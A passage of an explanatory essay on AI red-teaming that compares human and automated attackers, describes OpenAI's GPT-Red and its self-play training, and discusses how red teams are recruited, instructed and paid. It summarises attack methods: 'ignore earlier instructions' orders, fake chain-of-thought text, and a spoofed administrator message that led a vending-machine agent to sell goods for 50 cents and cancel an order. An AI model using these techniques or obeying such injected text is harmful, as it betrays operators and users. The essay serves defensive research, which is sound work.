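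On Crucible, the practice website, people can type into a chat window or write a program that sends messages for them. Mulla and colleagues compared the two approaches using 214,271 attempts collected over the 400 days ending in March 2025. They counted each pairing of a person with a challenge once, and classified it as automated if the person used a program at any point.

| Approach | Pairings | Solved |
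|---|---|---|
| Typing only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automation only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automation and typing | 187 | 63.1% |

The gap of about 22 percentage points is large, but it doesn't show that a given person would do better with a program. Someone who can write an attack script probably knows more about AI security than the average visitor, and might have solved more challenges by hand as well.

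She is probably also more determined, and the way the researchers identified automation makes this problem worse. They inferred it from the records rather than asking participants how they worked. They used simple rules, a statistical classifier and two language models that read suspicious sessions. One rule labelled any session of ten or fewer attempts as manual, so someone who sent three messages and lost interest counts as a failure of the manual approach.

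The mix of challenges is a less likely explanation for automation's higher success rate. Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, although on many of them only a few people automated. A fairer test would compare each person's success rate with and without a program on randomly assigned challenges.

Mulla and colleagues also report that people who succeeded by hand were often faster than those who used automation, especially when a challenge called for creativity. The evidence for this is weak. They say that manual solvers were 5.2 times as fast, but their medians, 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 with automation, imply nearly eight times. Their main example of fast manual work is a challenge they classify as systematic exploration, a category that is supposed to suit machines. They also give a manual solving time of 167 minutes for a challenge that, according to their own table, nobody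 solved by hand. They acknowledge, too, that people who solve a challenge by hand within a couple of minutes have no reason to automate it.

Two cases illustrate the difference between human and automated attackers. One person got a chatbot to reveal a secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting it as the answer to a riddle. On another challenge, a program failed 613 times and then succeeded with a request that contained a misspelt word. The program's success is a good example of Campbell's variation and selection, since nobody would have predicted that this misspelling would work.

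### Five hundred people against a search program

Nasr and colleagues gave human and automated attackers the same problems in a test of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The automated attacks broke most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. For the human attacks, more than 500 people took part in a contest with prize money.

The contest and one of the automated attacks had 29 scenarios in common, each combining an AI agent, a defence and a harmful action. In this attack, one language model writes variations on earlier attempts, and another scores and comments on each one. The program then builds on the promising variations, using up to 800 queries per scenario.

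| Attacker | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best of the three people who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program | 69% |
| The other two people who tried all 29 | Less than 69% |

The first row compares a crowd with a single run of a program. For the crowd, a scenario counts as broken if anyone succeeded, and up to 500 people may have tried it. Nasr and colleagues point out that the program's results varied a good deal between runs, so it would probably have broken more scenarios over repeated runs.

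Comparing the program with individual people is fairer, and the gap then nearly disappears. The best person led the program by about two scenarios out of 29. She was the best of only three people, and the program beat the other two. Even this comparison is rough, because people could decide how much effort to put into each scenario.

The crowd's perfect score may still be the most useful figure for a developer interested in coverage. Whether 500 runs of the program would match 500 people depends on how much the runs differ. The program tried codes, foreign languages, file formats and disguises. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks, though they describe this as an impression "at a glance". They concluded in October 2025 that developers could not yet rely entirely on automated testing.

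### A model trained to attack

Nine months later, OpenAI presented GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 it had trained to attack other models. The paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method, called self-play. In each round, the attacker gets a goal, such as making an AI agent leak private data, and one place to put its text, such as an email that the agent will read. It can test drafts on the defending model and read the results before it submits a final version. Training rewards the attacker if the attack works, and the defender if it resists and still finishes its task. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and the attacker has to find new ones.

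The first attacks to appear in training were blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions, and more elaborate ones came later. The researchers also found that, with the same number of queries, an attacking model succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it started afresh each time, especially when it had many queries. Machines, at least, therefore do not find attacks by repeated luck alone.

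OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares the model of that name with human attackers. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

This apparent reversal of the 2025 result may reflect a difference in how the two studies counted people's successes. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if anyone in the crowd broke it. The announcement describes the 13 percent as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe the same comparison as an average attack success rate. If 13 percent is the average for individual attacks, people may together have broken far more than 13 percent of the scenarios. Twenty independent attacks, each with a 13 percent chance of success, would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success.

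GPT-Red had other advantages. The scenarios were new to it, but it had trained against OpenAI's earlier models, whereas the human contestants saw the models only under random false names. The researchers also found that ordinary GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without being able to test it, did about as well as people. So the claim that GPT-Red is a much better attacker than the average contestant is convincing, but to show that it finds more than the whole crowd, the researchers would need to count the scenarios that at least one person broke.

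Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that the result does not mean GPT-Red is universally better than human red-teamers, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. The researchers set GPT-Red's goals and chose where its text would go, so it had no chance to invent something like Barry's company rule, which nobody had thought to test.

### Has a machine invented a new kind of attack?

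OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class of attack called fake chain of thought. The attacker writes text that imitates the target model's reasoning, and the model treats the attacker's conclusion as its own. These attacks worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 percent of the time.

Human attackers seem to have used much the same attack as GPT-Red at around the same time. In the human contest that OpenAI later rebuilt, the most successful of the 27 strategies was also called fake chain of thought, and Dziemian and colleagues found it in nearly 14,000 attempts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the AI company Reflection describes testing its own model, dates the first of these contests to the last quarter of 2025, but OpenAI does not say when GPT-Red found its attack. The human and automated versions may also differ in detail, because OpenAI's examples include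 attacks typed directly to the model, while the contestants hid theirs in documents and web pages.

Wallace and colleagues say the attack was "independently novel" at the time, and note that other researchers found it too. In Boden's terms, it was P-creative, because it was new to the system that produced it, but probably not H-creative. A developer that already had the contest results would have learned less from the attack.

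GPT-Red's best-known success also used a familiar idea, a false claim of authority, which Barry had used on Claudius. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to sell an expensive item for 50 cents, order a new product worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. It used false data to make its message seem to come from a trusted administrator. This took much less conversation than Barry's attack but more knowledge of how the system labels its messages.

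### Measuring variety

An attacking model can have a high success rate while relying mainly on one tactic. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each of two attacking models into 35 known strategies. The model trained against a defender that never changed settled on a single dominant tactic, while the model whose defender was learning at the same time kept using several.

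The study summarizes variety as an effective number of strategies:

effective number = 2^*H*, where *H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁ is the share of attacks that use the first strategy, *p*₂ the share that use the second, and so on. An attacker who divides her attempts equally among four strategies has an effective number of 4. If she uses one of them 85 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent, the number falls to 1.8, even though she knows all four.

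OpenAI had the same difficulty when it trained GPT-Red's predecessors against a single defender, as they often kept to a narrow group of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths helped. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was targeting each model's particular weakness. The predecessors' narrow range of attacks resembles Luchins's water jar experiments, in which people who had practised one formula stopped seeing alternatives. However, the models' narrow range came from the rewards they received, so the two may not have the same cause.

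Many other automated attacks get their ideas from people. The survey *SoK* (2026) finds that most jailbreak methods still depend heavily on human-supplied strategies and often produce repetitive prompts. Such a program adds speed and persistence to a human idea, so its success rate is weak evidence of whether machines can think of new ones.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse, a judgment they made by reading the attacks. They compared GPT-Red with people only on success. They could extend the comparison by sorting equal numbers of human and machine attacks into Dziemian's 27 strategies and counting the working strategies that only one side used. A developer would learn more from this count than from the effective number, because two attackers can each be varied and still use the same strategies.

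Some indirect evidence suggests that GPT-Red covers most of what people try. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, then replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest against it. None succeeded, apart from one that the software had marked wrongly. If GPT-Red had missed a whole family of human attacks, some of them would probably have got through. But these were old attacks written for other models, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a defence can stop every recorded attack and still fail against someone who adapts to it.

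### How creative are the models themselves?

On standard creativity tests, AI models seem to give consistently average answers and rarely excellent ones. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* tested 14 models on thinking of unusual uses for objects and listing unrelated words. All of them beat the average person on the uses test, but only 0.28 percent of their answers were as good as the top tenth of human answers. Newer models did no better than those from a year or two earlier.

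Different models also tend to give the same answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues repeatedly asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. A red team of 25 different models could therefore be less diverse than it looks.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and the evidence from late 2026 is mixed. In November, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. A month earlier, in *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an AI-generated proof from OpenAI of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open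 problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

One possible reason for the difference is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can try many ideas and keep the one that works. Nobody can check automatically whether a research report has picked out the right findings. The mathematicians had also stated the conjecture precisely, while Epoch's models had to identify what mattered.

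If this explanation is right, attacking a chatbot to achieve a fixed goal is closer to the proof. The goal is clear and software can often judge success, so machines may well find attacks that no person has thought of. Deciding which failures are worth looking for is closer to Epoch's tasks, and people may keep an advantage there for longer.

### When people get help from AI

Many red-teamers now ask a language model for ideas. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested how such help affects writers. They asked 293 people to write very short stories and let some of them get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another. The least creative writers gained the most from the AI ideas.

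An invented example shows why this could matter to a red team. Suppose ten testers working without AI each find five strategies, two that everybody finds and three that nobody else does. Together they find 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 strategies. With help from the same assistant, each tester finds six, but four of those are now found by everybody, so the team's total falls to 4 + 10 × 2 = 24. The developer learns of fewer strategies even though each tester found more.

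Help from a language model may also affect how people perform afterwards. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Harsh Kumar and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,100 people, one on listing unusual uses for objects and the other on finding a word that links three others. Participants got direct answers from a language model, coaching from one, or no help. The help improved results while people had it, but when everyone then worked alone, those who had received it did no better than the rest, and in some cases did worse.

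Neither experiment involved attacks. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's help made no significant difference to success but did not measure whether it made people's attacks more alike. An attacker also gets feedback that a story writer doesn't, so she may soon drop any of the assistant's suggestions that fail. Having testers write down their own ideas before they consult a model would be an easy precaution.

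### Who does what now

Developers use both human and automated attackers, and the automated ones do much of the repetitive work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes a fixed set of jailbreak tests written by attacking models such as GPT-Red. Half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, so that the model could not pass simply by recognizing an attacker it had trained against. Human red-teamers supplied some of the difficult requests in other tests, and outside testers also looked for jailbreaks.

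Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's automated test, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. But at that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

Gray Swan, the company that runs the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, sells automated attacks and also runs public contests for human attackers. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, the attacks it uses to test new models come from these contests. Once a person has found an attack, software can try it on every later model.

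Gray Swan relaunched its contest site in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for prompt injections, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the rules require a person to be in charge of each AI agent under test, and that organizers bar anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. When the site opened in 2024, contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker may have to set up a test environment and plant text or images where the agent will find them. About 15,000 people still belong to the site's online community,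 but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep members interested. He still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new site has practice challenges for beginners.

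## How should red-teamers be recruited, instructed and rewarded?

If fewer people are able and willing to attack AI agents, companies need to be more careful about whom they recruit, what instructions they give and what they pay for. They have little evidence to go on, because hardly anyone has compared different ways of running a human red team. Most of the relevant experiments are about inventing toys, designing cups and brainstorming, and the one large test of red-teaming instructions used AI models as the attackers.

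### Four sources of red-teamers

A company can hold an open contest, hire crowdworkers, invite specialists or bring in domain experts.

| Source | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open contest | Attracts people nobody would have thought to invite | Uneven effort and many reports to review |
| Crowdworkers | A predictable number of people at a known price | People paid by the task have reason to repeat whatever works |
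| Invited specialists | Succeed more often and can set up attacks on AI agents | May share the same training and habits |
| Domain experts | Can tell whether a dangerous answer is correct | May not know how to get the model to answer |

These groups also usually work under different conditions. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed in 2024, crowds accessed the models only through a programming interface, while some invited experts received versions without safety guardrails. An expert with an unguarded model can find out what information about poisons it can provide, but not how hard it would be to get past the guardrails.

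Some organizers ran a single round of testing, and others used early results to decide which risks to examine next. Working in rounds lets a company use each group of testers for what it does best. It could hold an open contest to find a system's weaknesses, then pay specialists to explore them and domain experts to judge how much harm those weaknesses could cause.

### The best of ten and the best of a hundred

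Suppose a company cares only about how good its best attacker is. If skill follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected skill of the best of *n* people is

*μ* + *σe*ₙ

*e*ₙ is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The skill levels in the table are invented.

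| Group | Mean | Spread (*σ*) | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 specialists | 1 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 open entrants | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 16 open entrants | 0 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 100 open entrants | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 specialists who vary more | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The best attacker among ten specialists is better than the best among ten open entrants, equal to the best among sixteen, and well behind the best among a hundred. This assumes that specialists differ from one another only half as much as entrants do. If they differ just as much, the best of ten specialists is as good as the best of a hundred entrants. Nobody appears to have measured both groups on the same scale.

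The calculation also counts only the best attacker, although a developer can use what the others find. Suppose finding a serious weakness takes a skill of 1.5. On average, 1.6 of the ten specialists would be good enough, compared with 6.7 of the hundred entrants. The entrants would find more in total, but the developer would have to recruit ten times as many people and read all their submissions.

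Red-teaming also takes more than one kind of skill. An attack on an AI agent may require a test environment, which people who can't program won't be able to set up, however many of them are recruited. A company that wants a hundred active entrants also has to sign up many more people.

### Choosing among applicants

About 800 people applied to attack the defence described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, most in response to a public announcement. The application form asked about their experience and included open questions. Claude 3 Opus, now long out of date, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers and six people it had found in other ways, 405 in all. It counted about 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the defence blocked at least three.

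Grading applicants on ethics is a sensible precaution when the task is to make a model discuss chemical and biological weapons, although a dishonest applicant can write an honest-sounding answer. Grades for effort and skill are more likely to exclude useful people. An application form tests how well somebody writes about attacking AI models, and some good attackers can't explain what they do. People writing in a second language may do worse, and newcomers have no past successes to describe. But Anthropic admitted some newcomers and turned away only about half of the applicants, so its screening wasn't especially strict.

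Anthropic does not report whether people with higher grades found more attacks. A company could check this by admitting a random sample of rejected applicants and comparing their results with everyone else's. If these applicants did just as well, the company could drop the grading and keep only the ethics check.

A creativity test would probably not be a good replacement for the form. Scores on divergent thinking tests are only weakly related to creative achievement, and nobody has checked whether they predict success at finding attacks. A work sample, in which the applicant does a small piece of the job, is more promising. In a 2022 review of employee selection methods, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation between work sample scores and job performance at 0.33. For a red-teamer, the obvious work sample is an hour attacking a practice chatbot, scored by how many different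 strategies succeed.

A company could still give its red-teamers a creativity test after choosing them, to find out whether the scores predict how many attacks they find. If the true correlation is 0.22, the same as between test scores and creative achievement, the company would need about 160 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Few red teams are that large, so several companies would have to pool their results.

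### Instructions for AI attackers

Some organizers tell red-teamers little more than to make the AI behave badly, while others provide hundreds of words of rules, examples and definitions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found this range when they reviewed 228 works on red teaming, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones, for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They then tested whether the differences matter.

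The researchers took five sets of instructions that Anthropic, Meta and other organizations had written for people. They had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and to a person's autonomy), each named at three levels of detail, from the general kind down to a single example. This produced 45 versions. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small AI model, wrote 100 attacks from each version and refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. Another model judged the replies, and 20,812 attacks gave usable results.

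| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly, or very specifically | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| Short, medium or long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| With examples, or without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm, or without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Very specific instructions worked better than broad ones only for psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, the success rate fell with each added detail. After adjustment for the other features, short instructions did best and medium ones still did worst. Feffer and colleagues found the same general patterns when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target.

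The result for specificity is the most reliable because the researchers varied it deliberately. They recorded length, examples and definitions but did not deliberately vary them. Whether a version had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original texts it came from, so those comparisons are between only five documents, even though the model wrote thousands of attacks. Any other difference between Meta's instructions and Anthropic's could explain the results.

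People may also react to definitions of harm differently from simulated participants. Feffer and colleagues suggest that these definitions may trigger refusals, but a person who reads a definition of self-harm will not normally refuse to do the job and may also be better at recognizing which replies to report. The researchers say simulations cannot replace studies with human participants.

The study also measured whether attacks succeeded, but not whether they were new. The instructions with examples had the highest success rate, but the model may have achieved it by imitating those examples. Counting the different strategies among the successful attacks would help show whether it did.

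Even with these weaknesses, the study gives organizers a good reason to publish their instructions. If a company reports that 5 percent of attacks succeeded, readers can't interpret the figure without knowing what the company asked the attackers to do.

### How examples limit people's ideas

Experiments suggest that seeing examples can make people's ideas less original. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, asked 94 students to invent toys and to draw creatures for an imaginary planet. Half of the students first looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, each of these features appeared in 24 percent of the creatures drawn by students who had seen the examples, compared with 11 percent for the others. Students in both groups drew about the same number of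 creatures, roughly three each.

In another experiment, the researchers told some students that examples restrict creativity and asked them to make their creatures as different as possible. These students averaged 33 percent, compared with 25 percent for those who saw the examples without the warning and 16 percent for those who saw no examples. With only 20 students in each group, the gap between 33 and 25 percent could easily be chance, but the warning clearly did not solve the problem.

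David Jansson and Steven Smith reported a similar effect among engineering students and professional designers in 1991. According to Smith and colleagues, people who saw an example of a spill-proof cup or a measuring cup for the blind copied its features, even unsuitable ones and ones they had been told not to use. They also tended to leave out whatever the example left out, such as an overflow device on the measuring cup.

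It could be a serious problem for a red team if testers overlook the same kinds of attack that their instructions leave out. If every example in the instructions is a message typed to a chatbot, testers may not think of hiding an attack in an email or a calendar invitation.

Later studies of design suggest that the effect depends on who sees the examples. *Design fixation* describes how Purcell and Gero failed to reproduce the effect with students just starting courses in architecture and industrial design, but succeeded with advanced mechanical engineering students. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, Jansson and Smith also found it in experienced designers, so specialists can't assume that their experience will protect them.

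Examples can also help if people are told to avoid them. In an experiment in Chicago, 144 students had three minutes to think of creative uses for a car tyre. Some saw a list of five common uses, such as a swing or a flower pot, with an instruction to avoid these unoriginal ideas. They had more original ideas than the other students, by about 0.6 standard deviations. Seeing the list without the instruction made no clear difference, and neither did a general instruction to avoid obvious ideas.

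When the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of the five uses, students who saw the photographs without the instruction had fewer original ideas than students who saw no examples. The instruction removed this disadvantage but did not clearly give students an advantage. Organizers might therefore do better to give testers a written list of known attacks than screenshots.

Asking directly for originality also helps. When people are told to be creative, their ideas are generally more original, though often fewer. Sameh Said-Metwaly's meta-analysis of testing conditions found a benefit from these instructions as well as from extra time. Everyone in the Chicago experiment had already received such a request, which may be why the general warning about obvious ideas added nothing.

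A red team could combine these findings by having testers write down their own ideas before they see any examples. The organizer would then hand out the list of attacks, explain that they are already known, and ask for different ones. Software can retest the known attacks in case a fix has failed.

### Working alone and sharing ideas

People usually have more ideas alone than in the group brainstorming sessions that Alex Osborn recommended. In 1987 the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe published four experiments on why this happens. They compared the ideas of groups who talked together with the pooled ideas of the same number of people working separately, counting duplicates only once.

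The researchers considered three explanations. People in groups might leave the work to others, fear criticism, or lose ideas while waiting for someone else to finish. Waiting mattered most. In one experiment, people sat in separate rooms, and some could speak only when a signal showed that nobody else in their group was talking. Those people produced about half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked.

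People attacking a chatbot each have their own keyboard and don't have to take turns, so Diehl and Stroebe's result is a better argument against long planning meetings than against putting testers in the same room. In a meeting, a tester also hears her colleagues' ideas before she has finished thinking of her own, and these could limit her in the same way as written examples.

Sharing ideas can help when people do it in writing. Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich reported in 1993 that groups of twelve who typed ideas into a shared computer system had more ideas than twelve people working separately, though groups of six had no such advantage. Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich found in 2010 that people who worked alone and then met as a group had more and better ideas than groups that worked together throughout, and were better at recognizing which of their ideas were best.

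Red-teamers also have reason to share their findings, because an attack that almost works for one person may succeed once someone else improves it. But they should record their own findings before sharing them, so that the organizer can tell which discoveries were independent.

### Paying for attacks

Most of the early attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed worked out of curiosity and for fun. Paying them might weaken that motivation, and Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan's 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments found some support for this concern. People who had expected a reward for finishing an interesting task continued with it less in their free time afterwards, by about 0.36 standard deviations, while praise led people to continue more.

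This matters most to companies that rely on volunteers, who may stop sending in jailbreaks once a paid programme ends. It does not show that people do worse work while they are being paid. A red team needs both quality and quantity, and Christopher Cerasoli, Jessica Nicklin and Michael Ford's 2014 meta-analysis found that enjoyment of a task better predicted the quality of people's work, while incentives better predicted the quantity.

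Rewards can increase or reduce creativity, depending on what they are for. Kris Byron and Shalini Khazanchi pooled 60 studies in 2012 and found that people tended to be more creative when rewarded for creativity, but slightly less creative when rewarded for merely finishing a task or doing it well. Most jailbreak bounties are of the second kind, because they pay for a successful attack whether or not it is new.

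In the defence test described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions the model answered. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks that an unguarded model would typically get. Anthropic found that the most successful participants had mainly exploited the marking. Some used their creativity to reword questions until they were nearly harmless, and others used it to obtain very long answers that happened to include many of the expected terms.

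The programme paid $95,000 in total. Anthropic estimates that participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, so the average payment was roughly $20 an hour. Participants who didn't earn a bounty got nothing except, in some cases, $50 for completing a survey.

One apparently complete success was due to a bug that let through some text the defence had flagged. Finding the bug was useful, even though it revealed nothing about the defence itself. A company that pays only for answers to fixed questions could miss such discoveries, so it should set aside some money for findings it did not ask for.

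*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a different scheme, which OpenAI used to test whether models follow their operators' instructions when users try to override them. The 127 participants were remote workers in the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to PhDs. Each had ten assignments, each combining one kind of task with one version of the model.

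Everyone received base pay. For each assignment, OpenAI also put $30 per assigned worker into a shared bounty, which was divided among those who succeeded. Most assignments went to 17 people, so the bounty was usually $510. At the 36 percent success rate for the original model, about six people would win and get $85 each. At the 12 percent rate for a version trained to resist such attacks, two people would win and get $255 each. A success therefore pays more on a harder target, and the company doesn't have to estimate the difficulty in advance.

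The scheme also discourages people from revealing their methods, because each additional winner reduces everyone's share. Guo and colleagues wanted this because copying would have made individuals look more capable than they were. It would be a disadvantage in a programme where testers are meant to build on one another's ideas.

Participants made an average of 52 attempts per assignment on the more resistant model and 33 on the original. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of greater effort, but people may have stopped when they won, which happened less often on the resistant model. When the researchers added a monitor that blocked more attacks, the average fell to 43, perhaps because people gave up. The researchers did not compare the bounty with any other form of payment, so its effect on effort is unknown.

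The scheme could reward originality by dividing the money among strategies before dividing it among people. Suppose five people share a $510 bounty, four using the same strategy and one using a different one. Under OpenAI's rule, each gets $102. If each strategy earned $255 instead, the four would get about $64 each and the fifth person would get $255. Somebody would have to decide which attacks count as the same strategy, and people would argue about those decisions.

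### When managers want the red team to lose

A company can recruit and pay red-teamers well and still use them poorly. *Organization Matters* draws on 17 interviews in China with red-teamers and people in related jobs. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after the software was built, when a serious finding can require expensive changes and delay the launch.

One interviewee's team broke into the back end of an AI weather forecasting system and found a weakness that the defenders could not fix. Managers ordered the team to stop because they wanted the defenders to win. Another interviewee's boss hinted that stopping would avoid trouble. Some red teams have too little status to resist this kind of pressure. In one government project, for example, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

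Narrow assignments can be just as limiting. One expert received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat any of them. This may satisfy a regulator, but it gives the expert little reason to look for other kinds of failure.

Close contact with developers may narrow people's ideas too. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model look for weaknesses related to the training and become less creative. This resembles the mental set that Luchins produced in his water-jar experiments. But inside knowledge can also help, as when Anthropic's staff thought of an attack that its crowdworkers had missed. A team with both insiders and outsiders would not depend on only one kind of knowledge.

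These accounts come from a small group of people, mostly men with less than a year of experience, so they cannot show how common such pressure is. They do suggest that having the red team report to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the release date would be an inexpensive precaution.

### The strain of the work

Red-teamers may spend their days reading about violence or looking at sexual images, often because they have just got a model to produce this material. Most of the employers described in *Organization Matters* offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said staff had to look after their own mental health, and others relied on colleagues for support.

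A woman at a technology company said her employer gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Some of the men had complained about its effect on them or left, and managers thought women were less likely to quit.

Sachin Pendse and colleagues argued in 2025 that red teaming brings particular risks because it requires people to act as someone malicious. They looked for remedies in jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy and conflict photography. An actor, for instance, may have a routine for leaving a role behind after a performance. These remedies are plausible, but nobody appears to have tested whether they protect red-teamers.

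Automating attacks can move the strain from human attackers to reviewers. Feffer and colleagues used only AI attackers, but still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they checked the results. Software can do more of the checking, but people will still have to review the cases that are hard to automate, which may include some of the most disturbing.

Pay can make the strain worse. A red-teamer who is paid only for successful attacks has a reason to keep working with upsetting material when she would rather stop. Base pay reduces this pressure, especially if she still receives it when she refuses a topic. Limiting how long each person spends on such material would also make room for newcomers, who may bring ideas the existing team doesn't have.

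### A programme for a new AI agent

Suppose a company is about to test a shopping agent that can read email and spend money. It has places for 80 testers and can pay a few domain experts to judge the results. In the table, "directly tested" means researchers have tested the element on people or AI models attacking AI systems. "Supported by analogy" means the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

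| Element | Status |
|---|---|
| Begin while the design can still change, and have the red team report to somebody who isn't responsible for the release date | Untested |
| Invite 15 specialists, because people who know more succeed more often | Directly tested, for success rates |
| Fill 55 places from an open call, to bring in people with other habits | Supported by analogy with research contests |
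| Choose those 55 by an hour's practice attack and an ethics check | Supported by analogy with employee selection |
| Give the last 10 places to randomly chosen applicants who passed the ethics check but did poorly on the practice attack | Untested |
| Describe the harm in broad terms and keep the instructions short | Directly tested, but only on AI attackers |
| Ask explicitly for original attacks | Supported by analogy with creativity tests |
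| Have everyone work alone at first, without examples | Supported by analogy with brainstorming and design |
| Then hand out a written list of known attacks to avoid | Supported by analogy with the car tyre experiment |
| Let testers share findings in writing after recording their own | Supported by analogy with brainstorming |
| Encourage breaks when people are stuck | Supported by analogy with puzzles |
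| Run automated attacks alongside the human ones | Directly tested, for success rates |
| Give everyone base pay and divide the bounties by strategy | Untested, although rewards for creativity have support by analogy |
| Have domain experts and people from affected groups judge the replies | Directly tested for affected groups, whose judgments differed from other people's |
| Limit exposure to disturbing material, offer counselling and let people refuse topics | Supported by analogy with other stressful jobs |

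The company could test some of these elements as it goes along. For example, it could give the list of known attacks to a randomly chosen half of the testers at the start and to the other half after the first day. Testers would have to keep their findings to themselves during the first day, and the company would then compare how many new working strategies each half had found that day.
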